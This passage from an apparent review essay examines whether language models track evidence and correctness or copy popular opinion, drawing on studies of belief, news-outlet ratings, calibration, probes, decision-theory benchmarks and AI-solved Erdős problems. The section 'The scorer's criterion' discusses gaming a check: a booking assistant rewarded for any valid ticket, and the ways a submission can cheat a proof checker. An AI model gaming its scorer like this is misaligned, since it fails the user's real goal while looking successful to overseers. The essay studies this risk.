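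In the same year, Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that models sometimes learned more during fine-tuning from data that had been useful for predicting later data than from data that was mostly noise. This more promising result looks like learning which sources to trust from their record rather than their tone. However, that record is about how well a source predicts text. If every later page repeated the myth that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, a source that repeated it would look more reliable than a doctor who denied it.

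Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024), in *Belief in the Machine*, studied a related ability, that of telling fact, belief and knowledge apart. The later journal version covered 24 models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek, and 13,000 questions. The models had to say whether statements were true, and also to respond to statements of belief, such as "I believe that…" or "Mary believes that…". The publisher's summary, Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), gives these averages:

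| | Models released before GPT-4o | GPT-4o and later models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on true statements | 84.8% | 91.1% |
| Accuracy on false statements | 71.5% | 91.5% |
| How much less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one | 38.6% | 34.3% |
| Reduction in accuracy on third-person beliefs | 15.5% | 1.6% |

The older models did markedly worse on false statements than on true ones, as we would expect if they tended to accept whatever they read, but the later models do not show this gap. Even the later models are no longer new, since GPT-4o came out in May 2024.

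The results about belief are odder. If a user writes "I believe that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon", that is excellent evidence that she believes it, and the correct response is to acknowledge that she does. The models tended instead to tell her that the Wall isn't visible from the Moon. A model that copied its users' opinions would not do this, so flattery doesn't explain the error.

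Nor do the later models seem unable to separate what someone believes from what is true, since they do it almost as well as they should for Mary. A likely explanation is that people who rated the models' answers preferred ones that corrected users' mistakes, and that the models now do so even when nobody has asked whether the belief is true. (Suzgun and colleagues did not test this explanation.)

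A model that answers questions about a believer with facts about the world will misapply the epistemic "should" when the believer's evidence is misleading. To say what a juror with strong but misleading evidence should believe, the model has to consider her evidence rather than what it knows about the case, so knowing more facts won't correct the mistake.

### Judging news outlets

Expert and ordinary opinion differ more on which news outlets to trust than on popular myths, where experts have usually published the answer and many ordinary people accept it. In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) had six models rate outlets as reliable or unreliable: GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Mistral Large 2, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.1 405B and Llama 4 Maverick. Developers have since released stronger models. The researchers gave each model the text of an outlet's homepage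 but no definition of "reliable". They then compared the ratings of 2,286 English-language outlets with those of NewsGuard, whose staff assess editorial standards, transparency and accuracy.

Depending on the model, the models gave the same verdict as NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of the outlets that NewsGuard called unreliable. They did less well on reliable outlets. Llama 4 Maverick called 35% of them unreliable and GPT-4o mini 32%. The models also wrongly rejected reliable right-leaning outlets more often than reliable centrist or left-leaning ones. Loru and colleagues do not think the models hold partisan views, and suggest instead that extremist language and misinformation often occur together in the training text. A model may therefore call a legitimate conservative newspaper unreliable because it shares some vocabulary with a conspiracy site. If so, the models learned an association that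 is useful on average and applied it even where the content of the page should have outweighed it.

The researchers then gave models only an outlet's web address. They scored the answers by F1, which combines the share of a model's positive verdicts that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds, and has a maximum of 1. Gemini scored 0.78 from the address alone and 0.86 with the homepage, while GPT scored 0.77 and 0.79. The homepage raised GPT's score only slightly, so most of its success must come from what it had already learned about the outlets.

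In a further experiment, 50 people in Rome and a system built on Gemini 2.0 Flash followed the same procedure for judging whether a news outlet was reliable. They chose five criteria from a list of six, ranked them, looked at the outlet's homepage and up to two articles, and gave a verdict. The researchers could compare the people's verdicts with the system's on 27 Italian-language outlets. The system identified all the unreliable outlets but did poorly on the reliable ones, whereas the people's verdicts had almost no relation to NewsGuard's. The system rated as unreliable 77% of the outlets that the people rated as reliable.

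People and the system nearly always ranked factual accuracy first. The system usually put transparency about ownership in its top three, as a professional fact-checker might, but people often ranked it last or left it out. People paid more attention to emotive language and the quality of the writing.

So the system did not simply reproduce ordinary people's judgements. It may have reproduced experts' judgements, since its training text probably included a good deal about how fact-checkers work and which outlets they distrust.

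### Epistemia

Loru and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion. They coin the word *epistemia* for an illusion of knowledge that arises when plausible wording replaces checking. They argue, roughly, that models often match experts, that they can do so almost as well without reading the outlet, and that the keywords the models give as reasons follow patterns in language. For unreliable outlets, these keywords included "conspiracy" and "deep state", but also "trump" and "biden". The models' agreement with experts therefore shows little about whether they judge as experts do.

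*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends the argument to seven differences between people and models, in grounding, parsing, experience, motivation, causal reasoning, metacognition and value. It holds that language models complete patterns and do not form beliefs. One of the idea's proponents writes in Scientific American that people reading a headline draw on expectations about the source, such as whether it has a history of careful reporting, and ask whether the event could realistically have happened and how similar situations usually unfold. The article claims that language models cannot take these steps.

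The experiment with web addresses doesn't support that claim. A well-read person can also rate a famous newspaper from its name, because a newspaper's reputation is evidence about it. According to the Scientific American article, human readers bring expectations about the source as one of several steps, and this is the step models seem to perform when they see only an address. The experiment does show that the models' verdicts depend little on the content of the page, which would be a fault if the content contradicted the source's reputation.

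The comparison with people is also too weak to support the argument. Loru and colleagues say that people's preference for factual accuracy probably reflects reasoning about content, while the models' preference comes from patterns learned in training. But they inferred this difference from other research and indirect signs rather than measuring it. Their human participants matched NewsGuard's ratings no better than chance, and seem to have relied partly on tone and polish. If relying on surface features shows that a model isn't really judging, the same would seem to apply to a person.

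A more direct test would separate an outlet's name from its content. Researchers could put careful reporting under the name of a notorious outlet, invented stories under the name of a respected one, or make up an outlet that nobody has rated. A model that had only absorbed reputations would judge by the name, while one that weighed the evidence would shift its judgement towards what the content supported. It might not shift all the way, since a notorious outlet could have copied one good article to look respectable.

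### Confidence

Evidence bears on how strongly to believe something as well as on whether to believe it. A model is *calibrated* if 80% of the claims to which it gives a credence of 0.8 are true, and likewise for other credences. A model can be calibrated by copying, so calibration does not by itself show that the model follows the evidence.

The two models that answered 1,000 questions about trains, one by copying the majority and the other by working from the timetable, each got 900 right. If each was also 90% confident in every answer, both would be perfectly calibrated overall. On the 100 questions that most people get wrong, however, the copier would get none right and the other model would get 90 right, though both would still be 90% confident. Calibration can therefore distinguish the two models only if researchers measure it on the questions that most people get wrong.

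Being calibrated also requires very little information. If the train is on time on 90% of mornings, Ben can be perfectly calibrated by having a credence of 0.9 every day that it will be on time. Ana might check the weather and the signalling reports, and have a credence of 0.98 on good mornings and 0.5 on bad ones. If five mornings in six are good, her average credence is also 0.9. Both can be calibrated, but only Ana can use her credence to decide which mornings to drive instead.

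Another difficulty in measuring a model's credence is that, as Hase and colleagues point out, a model can express doubt in two ways. Asked which platform a train leaves from, it might give the answer "platform 4" a probability of 80%, or it might be certain to produce the sentence "Platform 4, but I'm only 80% sure". Someone who looks only at the probability of "platform 4" will wrongly think that the model is certain in the second case.

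Hofweber and colleagues' definition of credence has this weakness, because it depends only on how often a model assents or dissents. A model that always answers "Yes, though I'm only 60% sure" always assents, so the definition gives it a credence of 1.

Fine-tuning on human ratings makes the difficulty more pressing. Hase and colleagues report that it encourages models to express uncertainty in words or not at all, and that the probabilities of their answers have become less well calibrated on some benchmarks. Raters could cause this poorer calibration by always preferring the likelier answer. If one answer follows a certain kind of question 80% of the time in pre-training, a model does best by giving it a probability of 80%. Fine-tuning with such raters then rewards the model for giving that answer every time, which pushes the probability towards 100%. The model may have learned what to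 say about platforms without learning anything new about them. Hase and colleagues conclude that nobody yet knows which, if either, reflects a fine-tuned model's real credences: the uncertainty it expresses in words or the probabilities of its answers.

### Looking for truth inside the model

Some researchers examine models' internal activity instead of relying on what the models say. They record this activity while a model processes statements labelled true or false, then train a simple classifier, known as a *probe*, to tell the two apart. Marks and Tegmark had some success with this method, but the probes Levinstein and Herrmann tested failed on negated statements.

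*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) objects that representations of truthfulness rely on superficial resemblance. One of its datasets, which Azaria and Mitchell compiled, shows why this is hard to rule out. It consists of simple statements on six topics, including cities and animals. What people usually say about such topics is nearly always true, so a probe might have found either truth or common opinion. The study also uses TruthfulQA, where the two often differ.

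But wording is again a problem with TruthfulQA. If six crude measurements can sort 68.9% of its answers, a probe that sorts 70% may have found little more than a representation of the word "not". Probes that relied on negative words would also fail when researchers added or removed a negation, which is one possible explanation of Levinstein and Herrmann's result. Namjoo and colleagues mention related work by Anderson and colleagues (2026), who argue that flaws in how datasets are built can also distort attempts to steer a model by altering its internal activity.

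The datasets' labels are also a problem. Hase and colleagues found that the CommonClaims dataset marks as true the claim that half of Americans live paycheck to paycheck. People dispute this, partly because it is unclear whether someone with $20 left at the end of the month counts. Another dataset marks "Los Angeles is known for its food" as false. A probe that agreed with every label in such a dataset would have found what the labellers believed, which may differ from what is true.

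Hase and colleagues describe another possibility, due to Jacob Andreas. Training text comes from millions of authors who disagree, so a model may infer what the current passage's author is like and predict what that author would write next. On this view, "beliefs exist only for individual agents being modeled in context", and the model has none of its own. A probe might then detect what the current speaker takes to be true, which would usually match the truth in an encyclopedia article but not in a flat-earther's blog. Testing the same statement in both settings would help show whether the probe is detecting truth or the speaker's opinion.

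Hase and colleagues say that fine-tuning for truthfulness may give a model beliefs of its own. But they say nobody knows how far current methods do this, or how far a fine-tuned model still simulates the people who wrote its training text.

### Models trained on controlled text

Nobody outside a commercial model's developer knows exactly what its training text contained. Betz and Richardson (2023), in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, avoided this problem by training small models from scratch on an artificial language. The language has names for 200 objects and two relations, which we can read as "leaves before" and "leaves after". The relations follow the logic of a strict order. Nothing leaves before itself, and if A leaves before B, then B leaves after A and does not leave before A. If A leaves before B and B leaves before C, then A leaves before C.

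The researchers trained the models on consistent texts and then measured their credences. These turned out to be incoherent. Betz and Richardson mention a possible reason, which comes from the theory of voting. Suppose that three writers each describe the order in which trains A, B and C leave:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer 1 | A | B | C |
| Writer 2 | B | C | A |
| Writer 3 | C | A | B |

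Two out of three writers put A before B, two put B before C, and two put C before A. No timetable can satisfy all three claims, so a model that gave the majority's answer to each question would contradict itself, even though none of the writers did.

An earlier study, *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, treats the way models form beliefs as this kind of vote-counting. It cites Kassner and colleagues, who also trained a model on artificial text and found that it formed beliefs mainly by memorising. How often the text stated a fact strongly influenced whether the model believed it. Although the model was small and early, this is one of the clearest cases of a model reproducing agreement.

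Betz and Richardson then had their models write texts expressing the models' provisional beliefs, and trained them further on those texts. The models' credences gradually became more coherent and came closer to the logic of the language. In the example of the three writers, any consistent set of answers disagrees with the majority about at least one pair of trains, so a model that took the majority answer to each question would be inconsistent. A model could still become consistent by copying one of the writers, since each writer's answers were consistent.

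In the last stage, Betz and Richardson gave the models new evidence. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.9 that B leaves before C, and learns that A leaves before B. If its credence about B and C doesn't change, its credence that A leaves before C should be at least 0.9. The models adjusted their credences in rough agreement with Bayesian learning, as long as they continued to train on their own texts. Without this training, they had much more trouble keeping their credences coherent.

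This is better evidence against copying, because the models changed their views on matters the new evidence didn't mention. Betz and Richardson conclude that their models are epistemic agents. Hofweber and colleagues would probably disagree, because these models have only learned to predict text, some of it their own, so truth has not become their standard. Training a model on its own texts also gives it no new information about the trains. The model might become perfectly coherent while believing that the trains leave in the order A, B, C, when they actually leave in the order C, B, A.

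Hase and colleagues use text closer to ordinary language. They take names and facts from Wikidata, an online database, and build in connections between them. For example, someone who studied at a certain school of architecture is likely, but not certain, to be an architect. They train a model on the resulting sentences, then edit it by briefly training it to state a new fact. They compare the edited model's probabilities for related claims with those an ideal Bayesian reasoner would have after seeing the same text and the new fact.

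Suppose that 70% of the people who studied at a school of architecture are architects, compared with 10% of those who studied at a music college. According to the text, Clara studied at the music college. Her job isn't mentioned, so the model can't copy the answer and should give a probability of about 0.10 that she is an architect. If researchers edit the model to place her at the school of architecture instead, that probability should rise to about 0.70. Researchers can also compare the model's answer with an exact one, rather than with the judgements of a panel of people who may disagree or be badly calibrated.

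Hase and colleagues give reasons to doubt that editing would cause such a revision. Pre-training uses a fixed body of text, and ratings come from a fixed set of judgements, so neither requires a model to learn to revise its beliefs as the world changes. A few more training steps on one sentence may only make that sentence more likely. If the model still gave Clara a 10% chance of being an architect, there would be at least three possible explanations: the editing method might be poor, the model might be unable to keep its beliefs consistent, or it might still be modelling its original text, in which Clara studied music.

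Hofweber and colleagues report experiments in which models' probabilities seemed to track the inconsistency of their training text. A model that merely reproduced its text could be inconsistent even if every document it learned from was consistent, as in the case of the three writers. Researchers who want to remove the text as a source of contradictions therefore have to check the whole collection, not just each document.

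### What copying can explain

The models in these experiments weren't always giving the most popular answer. A model that did so would do badly on TruthfulQA, and there would be no reason to expect it to agree with NewsGuard rather than with ordinary readers. But a model that copied well-informed people could get all these results, since doctors have corrected the myth about knuckles, and journalists and fact-checkers have written at length about unreliable websites. The models' calibration doesn't show whether they were copying, because copying a group whose reliability is known can also produce calibration.

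Copying is a weaker explanation of how Betz and Richardson's models revised claims that their new evidence didn't mention. But these models dealt only with how 200 objects are ordered, and they succeeded only after an unusual form of training. Their success shows that a model trained to predict words can learn to revise its credences in roughly the right way. This makes it more plausible that larger models could do so, but doesn't show that they do.

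Neither explanation accounts well for models' failure to acknowledge that users hold false beliefs. Almost everyone, expert or not, would agree that a person who sincerely says she believes something does believe it, and the evidence supports this. If models fail because raters like corrections, they have copied a preference about how to reply and applied it to a question about what someone believes.

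## What do experiments show about models' judgements of means to a goal?

Researchers who test judgements about means can state the goal in the question, but they still need a standard for marking the answers. In *STEER*, Raman, Amouyal and colleagues (2024) took theirs from economics. They surveyed the economics literature on rational decisions, divided it into many small skills, called elements, and tested 14 language models on them. *STEER* combines each model's scores with a rubric supplied by the user to produce a report card. A successor, *STEER-ME* (2025), tests microeconomic reasoning.

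The grades a model gets under the rubric depend partly on users' values. Two users could accept every score and still grade a model differently, because one wants help bidding at auctions and the other wants help saving for retirement. The scores can also depend on a disputed theory. Anyone who marked the common Allais choices as mistakes would be siding with expected utility theory against Buchak.

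Some older tests avoid such disputes. In *Comparing Rationality Between Large Language Models and Humans*, Karanjai, Alsagheer and colleagues (2024) gave ChatGPT the Wason selection task. One version shows four cards, V, S, 2 and 5, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The goal is to find out whether every V has an even number on its back while turning over only two cards. The right ones are V and 5, because a V behind the 5 would break the rule, whereas no letter behind the 2 could. Most people choose wrongly, and ChatGPT consistently did too, although psychologists had been publishing the answer since the 1960s. This early model therefore wasn't copying the experts, but researchers would need to find that its wrong choices matched the usual human ones to show that it was copying most people.

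### Changing the payoffs

A better test changes the numbers in a problem and checks whether the recommended means changes at the right point. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, did this with the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. The payoffs in their standard version are equivalent to these:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
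|---|---|---|
| Model cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Model defects | 3 | 1 |

In a prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns one point more whatever the other player does, yet both players do better if both cooperate. Kundu and colleagues told nine models how similar the other player was to them, from 0% to 100% in steps of 10, which makes the game resemble Newcomb's problem. Causal decision theory recommends defecting at any level of similarity, because the model's choice doesn't affect the other player's. On evidential decision theory, a model's choice to cooperate is evidence that a similar player will cooperate too.

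When the question didn't mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time. GPT-5.4 mini still defected at a similarity score of 100%. Six others, including Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, always defected at 0% and always cooperated once the score reached a point between 60% and 80%. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, its highest rate, and stopped cooperating at higher scores. Neither theory recommends cooperating with a fairly similar player and defecting against an exact copy.

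Two different assumptions about the other player can explain the switching points. Let *s* be the chance that the other player makes the same choice as the model. The question doesn't specify what the other player does otherwise. If it defects, cooperating is worth 2*s* and defecting is worth 1, so cooperating is better when *s* is above 50%. If it does the opposite of what the model does, defecting is worth *s* + 3(1 − *s*), and cooperating is better only when *s* is above 75%. With scores in steps of 10, the model should switch at 60% on the first assumption and at 80% on the second, which matches the two ends of the range in which the six models switched. Kundu and colleagues found both assumptions in the models' written reasoning, the first much more often. So two models with the same goal and decision theory could choose differently at 70% because they make different assumptions about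 the other player.

The researchers then raised the rewards for cooperating. The first calculation gives a threshold of 20% instead of 50% if each player gets 5 for mutual cooperation, a lone defector gets 6, and the other payoffs stay the same. Kundu and colleagues report that the models adapted fairly predictably to such changes and came closer to the formula when they reasoned for longer. The models more likely calculated their answers than recalled them, since they couldn't have found in a textbook what to do against a player who is 30% similar under a particular table of payoffs.

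Other changes had effects that the formula doesn't predict. Some models cooperated much less when the question described how different the players were instead of how similar, though "20% different" and "80% similar" seem to give the same information. Gemini, Grok and Qwen cooperated when told only that a similarity score existed and was unavailable. In a game with three players, where the formula again gives a threshold of 50%, cooperation was much harder for models. Kundu and colleagues also based some scores on random dice rolls and coin tosses assigned to the players. Matching coin tosses give two players no more reason to expect the same choice, but Gemini and Claude still responded to the score. These models seem to respond well to the payoffs but poorly to the evidence, because they react to the word "similarity" regardless of what was similar.

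Kundu and colleagues had another model search the players' written reasoning for 17 kinds of justification. It nearly always found the aim of maximising the player's own payoff and seldom found concern for the players' joint welfare. If the written reasoning reflects the models' actual reasons, they cooperated less out of kindness than because they judged cooperation the best means to a high payoff for themselves.

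Payoffs are close to goals, but a stricter test would give the model a goal few people have ever had, such as ending the game with as few points as possible. Causal theory would then recommend cooperating, because it earns one point less than defecting whatever the other player does. Against an exact copy, evidential theory would recommend defecting, because mutual defection gives each player 1 point and mutual cooperation gives each 2. A model that had only learned to associate similarity with cooperation would still cooperate with its copy, which is the wrong choice under the evidential theory it appeared to follow.

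### Skill at a theory and preference for it

In 2025 Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of Newcomb-like questions, which Kundu and colleagues use as one of their benchmarks. The set separates capability questions, about what a given theory recommends, from attitude questions, about what to do or which argument to accept. Capability questions have correct answers even for someone who thinks the theory is wrong. Oesterheld and colleagues found that more capable models tended to have attitudes more favourable to evidential theory. Kundu and colleagues report that Anthropic saw the same pattern when it evaluated its model Claude Opus 4.7 in 2026.

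Stronger models may favour evidential theory for reasons other than better reasoning. They may have read more of the online writing that defends taking one box. Developers may also have trained them alongside copies of themselves. When copies play each other, a training update that makes one more cooperative does the same to the others, so training would reward behaviour that looks evidential whether or not the theory is true.

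There is also no agreed way to check the conclusion. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) criticises decision theorists for often saying that one theory outperforms another without defining good performance. In Newcomb's problem, taking one box wins more on average, but taking both wins more if the contents of the boxes are held fixed. Choosing a measure comes very close to choosing a theory, so a benchmark that used either measure would presuppose an answer to the dispute.

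A model's preference can still be more or less coherent. A model that takes one box should also follow evidential theory in cases that look quite different. Emery Cooper reviewed the questions on which Opus 4.7 didn't fully agree with evidential theory, of which there were 17 after excluding some that were hard to interpret. On 13 of these, evidential theory recommends the same answer as two related theories that also favour one box, so sympathy for one of those wouldn't explain the disagreement. One of the 13 resembled the case of the smoker's gene, where evidential theorists reply that the smoker's craving is already evidence that she has the gene, so she may as well smoke. Opus 4.7 chose the answer that corresponds to giving up smoking. This is only one question, but it suggests that the model may sometimes pick whichever act would be good news, without working through the theory's reply.

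Some attitude questions don't measure attitudes to the theories very well. In an example from a comment on *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, an AI assistant notices that a program Alice has written will produce an agent that behaves more in line with causal theory than with evidential theory. The question is whether the assistant must warn her. Opus 4.7 said no all four times, which counts as the causal answer. A convinced evidential theorist might also say no, if she thought Alice could make up her own mind. Cooper left out 16 answers to questions of this kind and thinks including them makes the model look less evidential than it is.

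Researchers can also instruct a model to prefer one answer. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) includes a "one-box tendency" among the behaviours that researchers try to induce by altering a model's internal activity. The instructions describe the one-boxer as someone who trusts predictive systems and thinks long term, and the two-boxer as someone who wants immediate, guaranteed rewards. But in Newcomb's problem, both players want as much money as possible and receive their money at the same time. A model that learned from these descriptions would learn to imitate two personalities without engaging with the dispute between the theories.

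### Problems that nobody had solved

Unsolved mathematical problems have a standard of correctness that everyone accepts and no known answers for a model to copy. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) collects 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unresolved in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Each model got one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, no internet access and an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two conjectures. Four other models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, resolved none.

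One of the two results contradicts what the experts expected. A graph is a set of dots with lines joining some of them, and a colouring gives different colours to any two joined dots. Erdős and two colleagues considered infinite graphs in which every finite part is very nearly colourable with two colours. They suspected that such a graph could still need infinitely many colours, however strictly one defined "very nearly". Astra proved that three colours always suffice if the definition is strict enough. In further attempts with larger budgets, it also refuted a conjecture Erdős made in 1931. A model that copied expert opinion would have accepted both conjectures.

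It could have tried to prove them first and changed direction when that failed, but trying both directions and keeping what passes the check is also a good way to follow the standard.

Adamczewski and Bloom are cautious about how new the proofs are. An open problem has no published solution to memorise, but a solution may recombine known techniques, and even a famous problem can be solved by a small variation that everybody had missed. Commenting on an earlier test, the mathematician Daniel Litt told Scientific American that nothing in mathematics is totally without precedent. Across all its attempts, Astra produced six disproofs of the colouring conjecture, which seem to contain three distinct arguments. Mathematicians will need time to decide which ideas in them are new.

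People can mistake a model's retrieval of a known solution for a discovery. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, claimed that GPT-5 had solved 10 unsolved Erdős problems, but it had found solutions that mathematicians had already published (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a much larger set of results from an unreleased model, which used on average about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The release contained 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems, so the model produced a publishable result on roughly 9% of them. OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42%.

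The best known result concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis says that all the zeros in question lie on the line where the real part is 1/2. The model's paper proves only that none has a real part above 7/8, but until then nobody had ruled out zeros in more than a thin, narrowing region. Leech and colleagues quote the mathematician Frank Calegari, who says that nobody had imagined proving this without proving the full hypothesis. The result has a Lean proof, whose statement is short and uses a standard definition, which leaves little room for proving the wrong thing by accident.

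Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three papers one day after publishing them. According to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, a sign error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI corrected 14 more papers, and a company representative said it had published about half the results without full verification.

People also have to confirm that the formal statement checked in Lean matches the original question, and on 10 October, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet done so for the release. A different problem arose with OpenAI's earlier proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge compared the Lean proof with the paper and found that they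 don't correspond. Hansen thinks the Lean proof is probably a genuine solution. The company says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the paper would not explain how the verified proof works.

People and AI systems had solved 17 of the benchmark's 68 Erdős conjectures by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's release, according to *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) by the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch AI also warns that later models may learn the published proofs. A future model's solution to the colouring problem will therefore be much weaker evidence than Astra's.

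### From a proof to advice

To prove something, the model has to make many choices about means, such as which lemma to try, when to look for a counterexample and when to abandon an approach. Nobody had written down which choices would succeed on these problems, so the successes are good evidence that Astra can sometimes choose methods that work without a human answer to copy. The evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the model could try many things and the checker discarded the failures, so a model with poor judgement about methods could still succeed by trying many of them quickly. Of 68 attempts, 66 failed within the benchmark's budget.

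A method can also work without anyone having judged that it would. To test judgement directly, researchers could ask a model how likely an approach is to succeed before it is tried, then compare the answer with the result. Adamczewski and Bloom's records could be used for this. Astra resolved the colouring conjecture in all six attempts and two other conjectures only one time in three. It also failed 172 times on 56 conjectures that it never resolved. A model that could predict these differences would be judging means well, even if it couldn't prove any of the conjectures itself.

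Advice to a person also has to take account of her other goals. If an attempt costs $400 and succeeds one time in three, she should pay for it only if she values the solution at more than $1,200. The proof checker can't assess that judgement, because the benchmark has a single goal and fixes the budget for everyone. The benchmark also doesn't test whether a problem is worth solving. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that it measures only the solving, and that finding the right question is often the harder part of mathematics.

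A model can be good at solving mathematical problems and still give advice about them out of habit, without weighing the evidence. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes asking GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the high-profile results in the October release. The model called the result a serious hallucination that nobody should cite or circulate without a complete expert audit. This would have been sensible advice about a proof from an unknown amateur, since nearly all such claims are wrong. Whether it was sensible here depends on how much the result had already been checked.

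### Training on checked answers

The training that improves models at mathematics and programming might explain how they come to choose approaches that work. Suppose a pre-trained model is given a problem that most people get wrong. It gives the popular wrong answer 80% of the time and the correct one 2% of the time. Developers let it make 1,000 attempts, a program checks them, and about 20 earn a reward. Developers then adjust the model's weights to make those 20 more likely. Over many thousands of problems, this strengthens whatever the successful attempts have in common, such as checking an intermediate step or abandoning an approach that isn't working.

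Researchers disagree about whether this training gives a model new abilities or only sharpens those it acquired in pre-training. One argument for the second view is that a model can't be rewarded for something it never does, so training can only make more frequent what the pre-trained model already did occasionally. In the example, the pre-trained model has a probability of 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%, of finding the correct answer at least once in 200 attempts. Someone who gave it 200 attempts and had a good way to check the answers might not need the trained model.

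The obvious experiment is to give the pre-trained model many attempts at each problem and see whether it eventually solves everything the trained model solves. The result can overstate or understate the pre-trained model's ability. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, random guessing has about a 63% chance of finding it at least once in 1,000 attempts, so a success may be luck. (Lean proofs avoid this problem because a long proof is practically impossible to guess.) But a model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts will nearly always fail 200 times in a row, and so seem to lack the ability entirely.

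Defenders of the first view can add that training works in stages. A model that has learned to solve easy problems attempts harder ones differently, and some of its new attempts may succeed where the original model had almost no chance. After enough stages, "sharpening" seems a poor description of the change.

The dispute matters more for predicting how far models will improve than for deciding whether they track a standard. Even if training only raised the chance of a correct answer from 2% to 90%, the model would still have gone from usually repeating a popular mistake to usually avoiding it. It remains uncertain how far this change extends. A model that has learned to check its steps in algebra may or may not check them when Ana asks how to reach the slaughterhouse by ten, and no program can score its advice on whether she should go.

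### The scorer's criterion

Training a model on checked answers rewards it for passing the check, which may differ from doing what the user wants. If developers rewarded a travel assistant whenever it produced a valid ticket, it could learn to book the late bus, which is cheap and never sold out. Booking that bus would be an excellent way to earn the reward, even if the ticket was useless to the user.

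Adamczewski and Bloom check proofs with Comparator, a program that the organisation behind Lean maintains. It is designed to withstand a submitter that tries to cheat. It rejects proofs that establish a theorem merely resembling the conjecture, redefine a term to make the conjecture trivially true, or assume the result. It also rebuilds each proof from scratch, because a submission can switch off part of Lean's own checking. These precautions suggest how many ways there are to satisfy a weak checker without solving the problem, though they don't show that any model tried them.

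Careful checking can't remove the gap entirely, because somebody has to translate the goal into a form that a computer can check. In an earlier project that Adamczewski and Bloom describe, an AI system resolved nine formal statements drawn from seven Erdős problems, but only four of the problems were unambiguously solved. One problem used the word "density", which mathematicians define in several ways. The system disproved the statement on one definition and proved it on another, and on a third the question is still open. All the proofs were correct, but somebody had to work out what Erdős had wanted to know before deciding whether they answered his question.

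Researchers could test whether a model judges means by the user's goal or by its own score by telling it the goal and leaving an easier way to score well without meeting it. Suppose Ana tells a booking assistant that she has to arrive by ten, and the assistant is scored only on whether it issues a ticket. A train that arrives on time and a bus that arrives late would earn the same score. An assistant that judges means by Ana's goal should book the train, even if the bus takes fewer steps to book.

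## Do language models keep correctness apart from values?

If the train is the surest way for Ana to reach the slaughterhouse by ten, it is the surest way whether she plans to protest outside it or rob it. A model that represents standards of correctness separately from values should give her the same answer in both cases, although it may be less willing to help with a robbery. More generally, its instrumental and epistemic judgements should stay the same when someone changes the moral framing of a question or trains the model to have different values, while its moral judgements should vary more.

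If a model has only a general sense of what people approve of, changing one kind of judgement could change the others. But even if the others stay the same, the model could be repeating what people agree on, since people with very different morals say the same things about trains. The result would show that the model separates correctness from values, but not that it tracks a standard of correctness.

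### Duty and certainty

Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025), in *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared reasoning about what is obligatory or permitted with reasoning about what is certain or possible. The two kinds of reasoning share much of their logic. Whatever is obligatory is permitted, and whatever is certain is possible, but neither inference works in reverse. The researchers gave five models problems of both kinds, with one premise or two. GPT-4o, the best of the five on the problems about duty, scored as follows:

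| | Obligatory or permitted | Certain or possible |
|---|---|---|
| One premise, no examples in the prompt | 84.2% | 93.8% |
| One premise, with examples | 97.0% | 92.3% |
| Two premises, no examples | 78.3% | 62.9% |
| Two premises, with examples | 92.3% | 84.0% |

Neither kind of problem was consistently easier. The one-premise problems about duty also include some disputed inferences with no counterpart in the other set, such as the step from "You must post the letter" to "You must post the letter or burn it".

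These results are not direct evidence about the epistemic "should". Neither "It is certain that the train is late" nor "It must be raining" is a claim about what anyone ought to believe.

One result bears on whether approval affects judgements of correctness. On one-premise problems about duty, GPT-4o was right 94% of the time when the content agreed with common sense, as in "It is not obligatory to eat breakfast", but 72% of the time when it conflicted with common sense, as in "It is not obligatory to care for your children". Whether a conclusion follows does not depend on whether the premise is acceptable. But Ozeki and colleagues found similar effects with claims such as "It is not certain that fire needs oxygen", so the errors seem to come from accepted opinion in general, not specifically from moral values. People make the same kind of mistake.

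### Rewording moral questions

Language models' moral verdicts change when a dilemma is reworded. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) took 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They had a model reword each one while keeping the conflict the same, then asked four other models who was at fault. Two reviewers checked 100 of the reworded dilemmas and agreed that all of them kept the original conflict.

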